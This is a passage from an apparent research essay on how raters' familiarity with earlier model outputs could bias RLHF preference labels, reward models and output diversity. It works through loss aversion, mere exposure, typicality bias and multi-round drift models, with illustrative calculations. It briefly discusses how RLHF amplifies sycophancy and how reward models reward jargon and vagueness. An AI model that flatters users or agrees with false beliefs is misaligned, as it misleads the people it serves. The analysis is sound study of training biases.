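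Daily users are more likely than paid raters to meet the conditions for loss aversion. They know the current version, have learned which prompts work well with it, and will have to live with its replacement. When such a user chooses between two replies in a chat product, they may see one as "how it normally answers" and the other as a change to something they rely on. Some of their resistance would be reasonable, because learning how a new version behaves takes time. But a developer who reads these votes as judgments of quality would be counting the effort of switching against the new version, even though that effort is short-lived.

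### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed from ChatGPT's menu GPT-4o, which had been the usual model until then. Many regular users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The protests may have been loss aversion on a large scale, since the protesters had used GPT-4o daily, knew what had replaced it, and described the change as a loss.

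But they may simply have liked GPT-4o better. Its style was warm and rather flattering, and in April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made it too flattering. A person who enjoys that style would prefer GPT-4o to a less warm model even when trying both for the first time.

The formula shows why the protests can't settle the matter. Suppose GPT-5 gains one point of accuracy for each of two users. For one, the lost warmth is worth 0.8 points and λ is 2. For the other, it is worth 1.6 points and λ is 1, meaning no loss aversion. In both cases λl is 1.6, so both users choose GPT-5 with probability σ(1 − 1.6), or about 35%. Choices between the two models reveal only the product of λ and l. Separating them requires knowing how much people value the same warmth when they gain it.

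Studies of what protesters wrote face the same problem. Posts can show which qualities people missed and how upset they were, but someone who grieves for a lost companion may be loss averse or may have valued the companion highly all along. The posts also come from the users who minded most, because people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to write. Some of the anger was probably about OpenAI taking the choice away, which users could resent even if they thought the two models were equally good.

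How the preference for GPT-4o changed over time might help distinguish the explanations. If loss aversion was the main cause, people who moved to GPT-5 should have gradually come to treat it as their new reference point, and their preference for GPT-4o should have faded. If they liked GPT-4o's style better, the preference should have lasted. But a fading preference would still be ambiguous, because users also get better at prompting a model as they get to know it.

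The episode is good evidence that people can be strongly attached to a particular version of a model, but weak evidence about paid raters, who did not choose the product, don't depend on it and usually see no version names. It is more relevant to votes that a company collects from its customers soon after a change, when attachment, taste and the effort of switching would all lead them to favor the old version.

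### A training method based on prospect theory

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a training method from prospect theory, which might suggest that developers have already found loss aversion in their raters. They have not. KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. For each response it calculates

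$$r = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is how much likelier the response has become since training began. The method then assigns the response a value:

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the response is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Training increases this value, which makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The σ curve flattens at both ends, so responses already far on the right or wrong side have little further influence.

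The formula's reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, or the average r of the policy's own responses. It has nothing to do with anything a rater has read. The developer chooses two weights, λ_D and λ_U, which replace the original λ. Setting both to 1 removes the loss aversion, and the method still works in the same way. The value of 2.25 that Ethayarajh and colleagues quote for the original λ is the median from Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 experiments, in which 25 graduate students chose between hypothetical lotteries.

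KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimisation on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. This shows that the formula is useful for training, but the reasons may be unrelated to how raters think. In the same paper, a much cruder method that gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected response −1 did as well as direct preference optimisation on all but the largest model. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that direct preference optimisation belongs to a class they call "human-aware losses". They chose the name by analogy with software designed around hardware limitations, and they don't claim that such a formula fully captures human behaviour.

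Evidence of loss aversion in raters would have to come from their labels. For example, raters might penalise the loss of a quality more heavily when they are used to having it. KTO takes the labels as given, so if loss-averse raters marked long answers as undesirable because they missed the short ones, KTO would train the policy away from long answers, just as it would if the long answers were bad.

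## Why familiar text is preferred

A rater can come to favour a model's style even without loss aversion. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the *mere exposure* effect. People also tend to find predictable text easier to read, and may prefer it even when the author is new to them. Either tendency could raise ratings for the responses a model already gives, but only mere exposure depends on what the rater has read before.

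### Liking through repetition

*Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) begins with a news story about a student who attended a class at Oregon State University inside a big black bag. Over two months, the other students went from hostile to curious to friendly. Zajonc proposed that repeated exposure to something is enough to improve a person's attitude toward it, even if the exposure brings no benefit.

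Some of Zajonc's evidence came from word counts. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In 126 pairs, the preferred word was also the more common one in print. But people may write more about good things, so he also drew on experiments that varied how often people saw nonsense words and symbols, and these supported exposure as the cause.

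The usual explanation is *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take something in. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, describe two versions of it. In the first, ease is pleasant in itself, while in the second, people notice the ease, don't know where it comes from, and conclude that they like the thing. The second version, unlike the first, implies that the bias should shrink once experienced raters recognise the style, since they have less reason to mistake ease for quality when they know it comes from having read hundreds of similar answers.

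Mrkva and Van Boven think much of the effect comes from seeing something more often than its competitors, which makes it stand out. In one of their experiments, people saw some items nine times and liked them more when the other items had appeared fewer than nine times. The absolute number of exposures made no significant difference. If this applies to raters, a model that supplies most of a mixed queue should benefit more than one that supplies the whole queue, where there are no other styles for its own to stand out from.

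In a 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles, Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises with repeated exposure and then falls. The pattern held for visual material but not for sounds, and for exposures of less than ten seconds or more than a minute. A long response can easily take more than a minute to read.

The basic effect does not always replicate. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a failed attempt by Chow and colleagues to reproduce it with faces. Both younger and older participants preferred the younger faces, so the task could detect a preference, but repetition made no difference to their preferences.

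A larger problem for preference labels is that these experiments repeat the same face or symbol, whereas a rater rarely reads the same response twice and instead sees the same style repeatedly. Fluency theory gives some reason to expect liking to carry over to new responses in a familiar style, since people also find typical members of a category easy to process. Raters might therefore favor an explanation with the usual opening sentence and three headings even if its content is new. This is a guess, since most of the research used stimuli other than text.

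### Measuring a preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for a preference for predictable text in preference data. They call it *typicality bias*, and add it to the reward as a separate term:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, and π_ref is a *base model*, which has been trained to predict text but not to be an assistant. A response counts as typical if the base model gives it a high probability. If α is above zero, raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful responses.

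To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built at Nvidia. About 200 annotators in the US scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues paired responses to the same prompt that had the same correctness score, which gave 6,874 pairs. They treated the response with the higher helpfulness score in each pair as the winner, then tested how well the difference in typicality predicted the winner.

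The estimate of α was 0.57 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using the base version of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Raters preferred a response one standard deviation more typical than the other about 59% of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simpler check on four other datasets, counting how often the preferred response was the one to which a base model assigned higher probability. The share ranged from 52% to 62%, depending on the dataset and base model. It was lowest, at 52–56%, for the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's early project, whose labelers compared summaries directly. One of the other datasets has labels from GPT-4, so models' judgments may show the same tendency. This check did not control for quality, and better answers may be more predictable.

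### How typicality bias would sharpen a model

Zhang and colleagues insert their reward into the exact solution for KL-penalised training. Because exp((α/β) log π) equals π raised to the power α/β, the typicality term merges with the reference policy:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

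Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which favours outputs that were already likely under the reference policy. Suppose that policy can tell three equally good jokes about coffee, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 2, training squares these probabilities and rescales them to 66%, 24% and 11%. With a large enough γ, the model tells almost only the first joke, even if no rater thinks it is better than the others.

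The HelpSteer estimate of α, 0.57, has to be converted before we can use it in the formula. It applies to the *average* log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum over all its tokens. HelpSteer responses average 497 characters, or roughly 125 tokens, so for responses of that length we divide 0.57 by 125 to get an α of 0.0046. With β at 0.1, this gives a γ of 1.046, compared with 6.7 without the conversion.

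An exponent γ of only 1.046 makes a large difference because whole responses differ enormously in probability. In the HelpSteer pairs, one standard deviation of typicality is about 0.62 per token, or 77 over 125 tokens, so one response can be e⁷⁷ times likelier than another. In terms of scores, one standard deviation of typicality is worth about 0.35 points, so when two equally good responses differ by that much, training multiplies the odds of the more typical one by exp(0.35/β).

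| β | γ with 0.57 inserted directly (wrong units) | γ for a response of 125 tokens | Factor by which the odds of a response one standard deviation more typical rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.0009 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.009 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.046 | 33 |

These figures are calculations from the model, not measurements of any trained policy. They assume that responses have equal length, that training reaches the exact solution, and that all of the 0.57 is bias. They also cover only one round of training. Repeating the process with each new policy as the reference could compound the effect.

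The derivation also uses the same π_ref as both the measure of typicality and the reference policy in the KL penalty. Developers usually set the penalty relative to a model that has already had some assistant training, which may write quite differently from a base model. In that case, typicality bias favours text that is likely under the base model, regardless of how likely it is under the current model. If the current model has started opening every answer with an odd joke, the bias could help remove that habit.

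### Whether α measures a bias

Two answers with the same correctness score can still differ in clarity, and a rater who prefers the clearer one is doing the job properly. HelpSteer includes a *coherence* score, which covers consistency and clarity of expression. Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63, but Zhang and colleagues did not match on it.

This is a serious gap because predictability and coherence are hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues measured the coherence of their own models' responses automatically, using *perplexity* under a base model. Perplexity is the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token, so it carries the same information as the measure Zhang and colleagues used for typicality. Some of the 0.57 is therefore probably a reward for clear writing. Matching the pairs on coherence as well would show how much, and the dataset already contains the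 scores needed to do this.

Correctness scores also have only five levels, so two responses that both got a 3 may not be equally accurate. The typical one may tend to be more accurate, particularly because many HelpSteer prompts ask for a summary or for facts from a supplied text, and a predictable answer to such a prompt often sticks to the source.

Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 0.57 could also be too low. Mrkva and Van Boven cite research in which fluency made statements seem truer. If predictable responses got undeservedly high correctness scores, matching on those scores would have removed part of the bias being measured. So 0.57 isn't strictly an upper limit, though the missing control for coherence looks like the larger problem.

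Even if α were entirely bias, it would not be evidence of drift toward existing behaviour. A base model's probabilities reflect the text it was trained on, not what a particular rater has read. Raters who had never seen the current model's outputs should also prefer typical text, so typicality bias could raise p₀ and p₁ equally, leaving no difference between them.

HelpSteer can't be used to measure the effect of exposure either. A single 43-billion-parameter Nvidia model wrote all the responses, and the annotators scored about 190 each on average, so they had some chance to get used to its style. But no comparison group scored the same responses without that experience. Testing the effect of exposure would require adding a second term to the reward, for typicality under the current model, and checking whether its weight grows as raters read more of that model's outputs.

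### Other reasons models lose variety

Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as a fundamental cause of *mode collapse*, in which a trained model keeps giving the same few answers. But work from 2026 suggests that models can lose much of their variety even without raters' influence.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model family Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One line of models, Think, first learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. This step removed 62% of the base model's variety, and the preference training that followed removed another 4 points. A second line, Instruct, imitated answers from more sources and lost 38% in this first step, then another 23 points in preference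 training.

Both Olmo 3 lines kept little more than a third of their original variety, and most of the loss came before any preference training. But the answers they were trained to imitate came from models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which had been through training of their own. The study can't rule out that raters' typicality bias had already narrowed those models and that Olmo 3 inherited the effect. Some of the loss was also welcome, since a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers.

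*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) avoids the inheritance problem by training only on responses that people wrote. In all four settings it covers, giving more weight to the responses people preferred made the trained model worse at covering the range of human responses. When the researchers shuffled the same weights at random among the responses to each prompt, coverage fell by at least as much. Unequal weighting therefore reduces variety regardless of which responses get more weight, so a narrower model is not by itself evidence that raters favour typical text.

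Training models to imitate people can also restore variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four models on human answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, in three of the four models, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started with more variety than people, and training reduced it toward the human level. A preference for typical text would be harder to remove by training on more human data, because more labels from the same raters would only make the estimate of that preference more precise.

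Some evidence favours typicality. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that when a task calls for a random answer, the answer favoured by one family's base model can predict the one a different family's models settle on after alignment. Shared training text would explain this well, but raters getting used to one particular model would not, because the two families were trained separately.

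As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues also proposed asking the model for several responses together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one response at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found this method about as good as asking for many answers without probabilities, or slightly worse. Even so, the prompt's success suggests that trained models still have more variety than they usually show, though it does little to explain why they stopped showing it.

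### When a familiar style becomes tiresome

Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a story about a bear and got three in a row in which an old bear "ambled through" a misty or autumnal forest. A rater may find one such story charming, but after reading thirty may choose anything else.

The rise and fall that Montoya and colleagues found could produce this change. As an illustration, suppose that after n outputs in a style, familiarity adds

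$$0.006\,n - 0.00003\,n^2$$

points to the score of the next one. The bonus peaks at 0.3 points after 100 outputs, when a rater would choose the familiar style over an equally good alternative 57% of the time. It is back to zero after 200. After 250 it is −0.375, and the rater chooses the familiar style only 41% of the time. A project that averaged over new and experienced raters might find no drift at all, though both groups were biased.

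The numbers are invented, and nobody knows where the peak would be for a writing style. In the mere-exposure experiments that Mrkva and Van Boven review, participants saw a symbol up to 243 times. Anthropic's busiest crowdworkers in 2022 may have judged thousands of pairs from a single model, so a curve fitted to those short experiments can't be trusted that far outside their range.

Exposure probably doesn't affect raters' views of all a model's habits in the same way. Mrkva and Van Boven found that it makes judgments more extreme as well as more favourable, and earlier work found that it improves people's views of things they like or feel neutral about more than their views of things they dislike. A rater may therefore grow fond of a model's clear headings but come to find its flattery hard to bear, even if it was only mildly irritating at first.

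There is little direct evidence on experienced raters, and it doesn't show much fatigue. The preferences of OpenAI's summarisation labelers stayed steady, which is weak evidence against both growing dislike and growing fondness. The people who protested the loss of GPT-4o weren't tired of its style, but users who were tired of it would have had no reason to protest.

The format of a preference label also makes repetition hard to penalise. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, the Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of the base model's variety in story writing, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Each comparison involved single stories, so the judge could not penalise a formula for recurring across many of them. A person who remembers the model's earlier stories can notice the formula, and marking it down would give useful information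 if customers will also read many stories from the model. In that case, exposure to earlier outputs would improve the labels while pushing them away from the model's existing behaviour.

Fatigue with AI prose in general may not change a rater's label. Karouzos and colleagues cite research showing that aligned models from many families write alike. A rater who is tired of that style may therefore dislike both responses and choose between them for some other reason.

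## How a shifted judgment changes labels and the reward model

Suppose a rater has grown so tired of AI prose that every explanation of the blue sky now seems a point worse than it once did. The pond answer drops from 3 to 2 and the textbook paragraph from 2 to 1. The pond answer is still one point ahead, so the rater still picks it 73% of the time. Any shift c that applies to both responses cancels:

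$$(r(A)+c) - (r(B)+c) = r(A) - r(B)$$

Earlier outputs can therefore change how a rater judges every response on the screen without changing how the rater chooses between them. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt also leaves the optimal policy for the KL-penalised training problem unchanged, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt.

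This is one reason to collect comparisons instead of ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some annotators' scores averaged 2.30 and others' as much as 3.65. When annotators chose between two items, their rankings agreed more closely. Santhanam and colleagues found a 14-point rise in ratings of chatbot replies. If every reply had gained equally, the rise would not have changed which replies people chose.

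Comparisons calculated from ratings are less protected from a shift in judgment. If a rater would have given two responses 4 and 5 out of 5 but becomes a point more generous, both get a 5 and the preference disappears. Earlier outputs could also change the gap between the responses, for instance by boring the rater, who then pays less attention. Halving a one-point gap lowers the better response's share of preferences from 73% to 62%. That makes the labels noisier, but it doesn't favour one style over another.

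### Adding resemblance to the Bradley–Terry formula

A shift survives in the labels only if it is larger for one response than for the other. We can represent this with an extra term:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + w\,[s(A) - s(B)]\big)$$

Here s, between 0 and 1, is how closely a response resembles the earlier outputs the rater has read, and w is the number of points a response gains for full resemblance. w is positive for assimilation and liking for the familiar, and negative for contrast and fatigue. If the pond answer has a resemblance of 0.8, the textbook paragraph has 0.3, and w is 0.4, the pond answer gains 0.2 points relative to the textbook paragraph.

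Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the same point about flattery in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Only *mixed pairs*, in which one response agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it, can teach a reward model to value agreement over correction. They also show that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices, this happens only if the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response is positive across mixed pairs. This average gives strong preferences more weight than mild ones. Suppose raters pick the pond answer 55% of the time in each of nine pairs but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where the pond is badly confusing. The average is then −0.11, so the reward model scores pond answers slightly lower overall, even though most raters preferred them in nine of the ten pairs.

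The reward model has no separate parameter for w, so it learns r + ws as if the whole sum were quality. This is easiest when all the raters have read the same model's outputs, because resemblance then depends only on the text. If each rater is used to a different assistant, their resemblance terms differ and partly cancel.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows that labels can change while the underlying reward stays fixed. The study used a driving game with known rewards, in which a vehicle lost a point per move, gained one per coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Showing people calculations about two routes, or training them to compare routes in a particular way, changed which route they preferred. But the researchers were deliberately teaching people how to choose, and nobody was judging text, so the study gives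 no value for w.

### How much close calls matter

A fixed shift in scores changes the labels most when the two responses are nearly equal. With a net shift of 0.2 toward the familiar response:

| Familiar response's lead in quality | Chosen without the shift | Chosen with the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 55% |
| 1 point | 73% | 77% |
| 2 points | 88% | 90% |
| 3 points | 95% | 96% |

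A small shift d changes the chance of choosing the familiar response by about d × p(1−p), where p is the original chance. The change is largest when p is 50%. The table uses the same shift for clear and close cases, but resemblance may matter less in clear ones, since a rater who spots a factual error has little reason to care whether the answer sounds familiar. The effect would then be even more concentrated in close calls.

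Close calls seem to be common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These counts leave out pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, which are presumably the closest calls. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively. Models tend to have settled habits in length and formatting.

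However, raters can disagree without finding the choice hard. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. A shift of 0.2 points would change few of those votes.

Disagreement rates also let us estimate the average effect without knowing the quality gap in each pair. If each rater picks A with probability p, two raters disagree with probability 2p(1−p). The average change in the labels is therefore about

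$$\text{change} \approx d \times \frac{\text{disagreement rate}}{2}$$

Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers about 37% of the time, which gives a change of 3.7 percentage points for a shift of 0.2. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people judge pairs from the same dataset, and they disagreed with the existing labels 44% of the time, which gives 4.4 points. In the small experiment mentioned earlier, ten people rejudged pairs after three days and contradicted themselves 32% of the time, which gives 3.2 points. Differences in taste between people don't inflate that last figure, but it comes from only 75 comparisons.

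Wu also tested how much close calls matter to a reward model by reversing 30% of the labels in Anthropic's data. This nearly destroyed the reward signal when the reversed pairs had the smallest score gaps, but left it mostly intact when they had the largest. The test doesn't simulate drift, because reversing the label on every close pair is far harsher than moving the odds from 50% to 55%, and the reversals had no shared direction. It still suggests that errors in close calls can harm a reward model.

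### Why more labels do not remove a bias

If two responses are equally good and 10,000 unbiased labels compare responses like them, the share choosing the familiar one will typically fall within about half a percentage point of 50%:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005$$

With 100 labels this standard error is five points, so a five-point bias would be hard to distinguish from chance. With a million labels the standard error falls to a twentieth of a point, but the bias is still five points, because collecting more labels from the same raters reduces only the random error.

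Random mistakes, by contrast, average out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which simulated noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Reward followed the same trend as without noise, though the fit was slightly looser.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this distinction to stress, which they suspect may change what raters reward. If a condition affects a fraction f of the labels and shifts those by δ, the average across all labels moves by fδ. In one example, a shift of 15 percentage points in 20% of the labels moves a tie to 53%, and the reward model learns a lead of 0.12 points. They chose these numbers as illustrations and don't claim to have found such a shift in real data. The same arithmetic applies to raters who have read earlier outputs.

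Their calculation also shows why a large workforce may give less precision than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and shared conditions produce a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels give only about as much precision as labels from 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but doesn't make it larger.

Majority voting enlarges such a bias, as it did with label suggestions. If each rater has a 55% chance of picking the familiar response, a majority of five picks it 59% of the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that developers commonly train on the majority choice. In their MultiPref tests, a reward model trained this way gave the response it scored higher an average 66% chance of winning in pairs that most raters had called a tie. Training on every individual label reduced this to 58%.

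### Unstable harm ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many labels used in RLHF don't reflect a genuine preference. In one dataset, the same person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset in which people in the US rated how harmful prompts were on a scale of 0 to 100. For each rater, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much the ratings varied across random sets of that person's prompts. They counted raters with less variation within themes as more consistent. When they filtered out the inconsistent raters, the majority harm label flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

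So the choice of raters can change many labels. The inconsistent raters here were more lenient than the others, which is evidence against treating their ratings as harmless noise. But the measure of consistency is debatable. Prompts about privacy can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful rater who separates the mild ones from the severe ones may look inconsistent. Some labels would also have changed by chance. In a simulation that sampled five raters at a time, 17 prompts changed label with only the more consistent raters, and 11 with only the less consistent ones.

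The result doesn't test anchoring, because Ghafouri and colleagues didn't vary what raters had seen beforehand. The raters in *PluriHarms* (2026) also judged prompts, not model responses, and they rated each prompt on its own. A prompt counted as harmful if most of its ratings passed 50, so a group that is uniformly 13 points more lenient would flip the label of every borderline prompt. If the same group had to say which of two prompts was worse, the 13 points would cancel. The 18.6% therefore can't be used to estimate how many preference labels would flip. It does show that many judgments are unstable, and context can probably sway those most easily.

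### What the reward model learns from a small tilt

The estimates above assume that the reward model learns exactly the tilt in the labels. In practice it may rely on a feature more than the people who supplied the labels did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time, then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority choice of three people for each pair.

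Averaged over the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. On these rewritten pairs, feature strength correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36). The mismatch was largest for jargon and vagueness and smallest for structure, which people also liked.

The training data contained similar but milder tilts. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, the structured response won 65.5% of the time when the other had no such structure, and the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The jargon figure equals about 0.18 points, close to the 0.2 in the example above. So a tilt of that size can occur alongside a substantial misreading of what people want, but the study doesn't show that the tilt caused the misreading. The responses with jargon may have been better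 in other ways, and the people who judged the rewritten pairs weren't the ones who labeled the training data.

A reward model that relies on such features may be working correctly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses the same training data, points out that the surface cues do predict which response was chosen. Noise may increase this reliance. When Wu reversed 30% of labels at random, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

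Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, provide causal evidence by adding the bias themselves. They removed examples containing lists or bold text from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs that were identical except that the preferred response had the format. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs for each format, again with the same content on both sides:

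| Biased pairs added | Reward model favours the list | Reward model favours bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the formatted ones were removed, so 0.7% was at most about 500 pairs. Drift could change more labels than that. Suppose every rater had read the model's earlier outputs, one response resembled those outputs more than the other in 40% of the 71,600 pairs, and the labels in those pairs moved by 3.7 percentage points, as in the estimate from Anthropic's data. About 1,060 labels would change.

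But those changed labels would be much harder to learn from. In the experiment, every added label favoured the format, nothing else distinguished the two responses, and no remaining example contradicted the pattern. Labels changed by drift would be scattered among thousands that contradict the pattern, in pairs that also differ in accuracy, tone and much else. The experiment shows how quickly a reward model can learn a clean pattern, but it didn't test how well one learns a pattern this faint.

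The percentages in the table also exaggerate the change in scores. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so even a lead of 0.01 counts as a win. If it has learned that ponds are worth exactly 0.2 points, it will score the pond answer higher in 100% of otherwise equal pairs, while predicting that raters would choose it only 55% of the time. A rise from 51% to 77.5% therefore shows that lists won more often, but not by how much. The size of the lead matters in policy training, which uses the scores themselves.

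### How far one round's labels could move

For a single round, before any accumulation over later ones, the change across all labels is roughly the product of four numbers. They are the share of labels from raters who have read relevant earlier outputs, the share of pairs in which one response resembles those outputs more, the net shift in such pairs, and half the disagreement rate. Nobody has measured the first three for a current project, so the table shows what different assumptions imply:

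| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from exposed raters | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Pairs that differ in resemblance | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Net shift toward the familiar response | 0.05 points | 0.2 points | 0.36 points |
| Half the disagreement rate | 0.16 | 0.185 | 0.22 |
| Change where an exposed rater judges such a pair | 0.8 percentage points | 3.7 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
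| Change across all labels | 0.04 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points | 6.3 percentage points |
| Labels changed per 10,000 | 4 | 74 | 634 |

The highest shift, 0.36, comes from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's status quo experiments and is probably too high for paid raters. The shifts of 0.2 and 0.05 are guesses, as are the share of raters exposed and the share of pairs that differ. The disagreement figures come from the three comparisons described above.

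The calculation also assumes that each pair gets one label, that the shift is the same in close and clear cases, and that exposed raters don't get unusually close pairs. Majority voting would raise the totals, and a shift that fades in clear cases would lower them. The true shift could also be zero, since anchoring had no detectable effect in the forced-choice experiment on counting letters. If contrast or fatigue outweighs familiarity, the shift would be negative, and under the same assumptions labels could move away from the model's existing behaviour by up to about six percentage points.

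## What happens over many rounds

A shift of 0.7 percentage points in one round's labels, the middle estimate above, would matter little if it stayed that size but could matter a lot if every round added to it. Whether it grows depends mainly on what raters take as their standard and on which model the developer trains from next. The three mathematical models below cover a smooth pull toward the current version, loss aversion, and a liking for familiar text. Their results follow from stated assumptions, and nobody has fitted them to real raters.

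### A smooth pull toward the current version

Suppose answers differ only in length. Raters who had seen no earlier outputs would like answers of θ words best, and in round t the policy writes s_t words on average. Exposed raters dislike distance from the ideal and also distance from what they are used to, so they score an answer of x words as

$$-(x-\theta)^2 - b\,(x-s_t)^2$$

where b is the strength of the pull. The best-scoring length is a weighted average of the ideal and the current length. If training takes the policy all the way there, then

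$$s_{t+1} = \frac{\theta + b\,s_t}{1+b}$$

If the ideal is 150 words, the first model writes 250, and b is 0.5, the next three versions write 183, 161 and 154 words. The gap shrinks from 100 words to 33, 11 and then 4. The pull slows the change but can't stop it, because the raters' standard moves along with the model. If the pull is strong, a short project could still end before the gap has mostly closed. With b = 4, the gap takes five rounds to shrink to 33 words, and Anthropic's weekly collection in 2022 lasted only about five weeks.

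The gap stays at 33 words in every later round if raters keep the first model as their anchor, perhaps because the rating guide still uses its answers as examples. In the formula, s₀ then replaces s_t. Raters who compare new answers with the average of all the versions they have read fall in between. Their gap shrinks from 33 to 22, 17, 14 and 12, and is still about 5 after twenty rounds.

Contrast would make b negative. At b = −0.2, the policy overshoots the ideal, falling to 125 words, and then rises to 156, so it still approaches the ideal, but from alternating sides. At b = −0.5, it would swing between 50 and 250 words indefinitely.

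A KL penalty also slows change and can produce the same equation with unbiased raters. If the policy's answer lengths follow a bell curve and the developer penalises movement away from the previous version, the average length follows that equation, with b determined by β and the width of the curve.

### Trade-offs that raters refuse in both directions

Under loss aversion, a rater used to the current version accepts a change on balance only if its gain g is more than λ times its loss l. Undoing the change would gain l and lose g, so a rater used to the new version accepts the reversal only if l is more than λ times g. Raters therefore refuse both the change and its reversal when

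$$\frac{1}{\lambda} < \frac{g}{l} < \lambda$$

If raters weigh losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2), they refuse both a change and its reversal whenever the change's gain is between half and twice its loss, so whichever version came first survives.

Suppose that slightly lengthening an answer of n words adds thoroughness worth 200/n times the brevity lost. Unbiased raters would lead the policy to 200 words, where the gain and loss are equal. If raters weigh losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2), a policy that starts at 50 words gets longer until it reaches 100, and one that starts at 600 gets shorter until it reaches 400. A policy that starts anywhere between 100 and 400 stays at that length, however many rounds follow.

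A smooth pull toward the current length never has this effect, because the first extra word brings the policy nearer to the ideal and adds almost no penalty. Loss aversion makes even the first lost unit of brevity count double, so raters can reject a small improvement.

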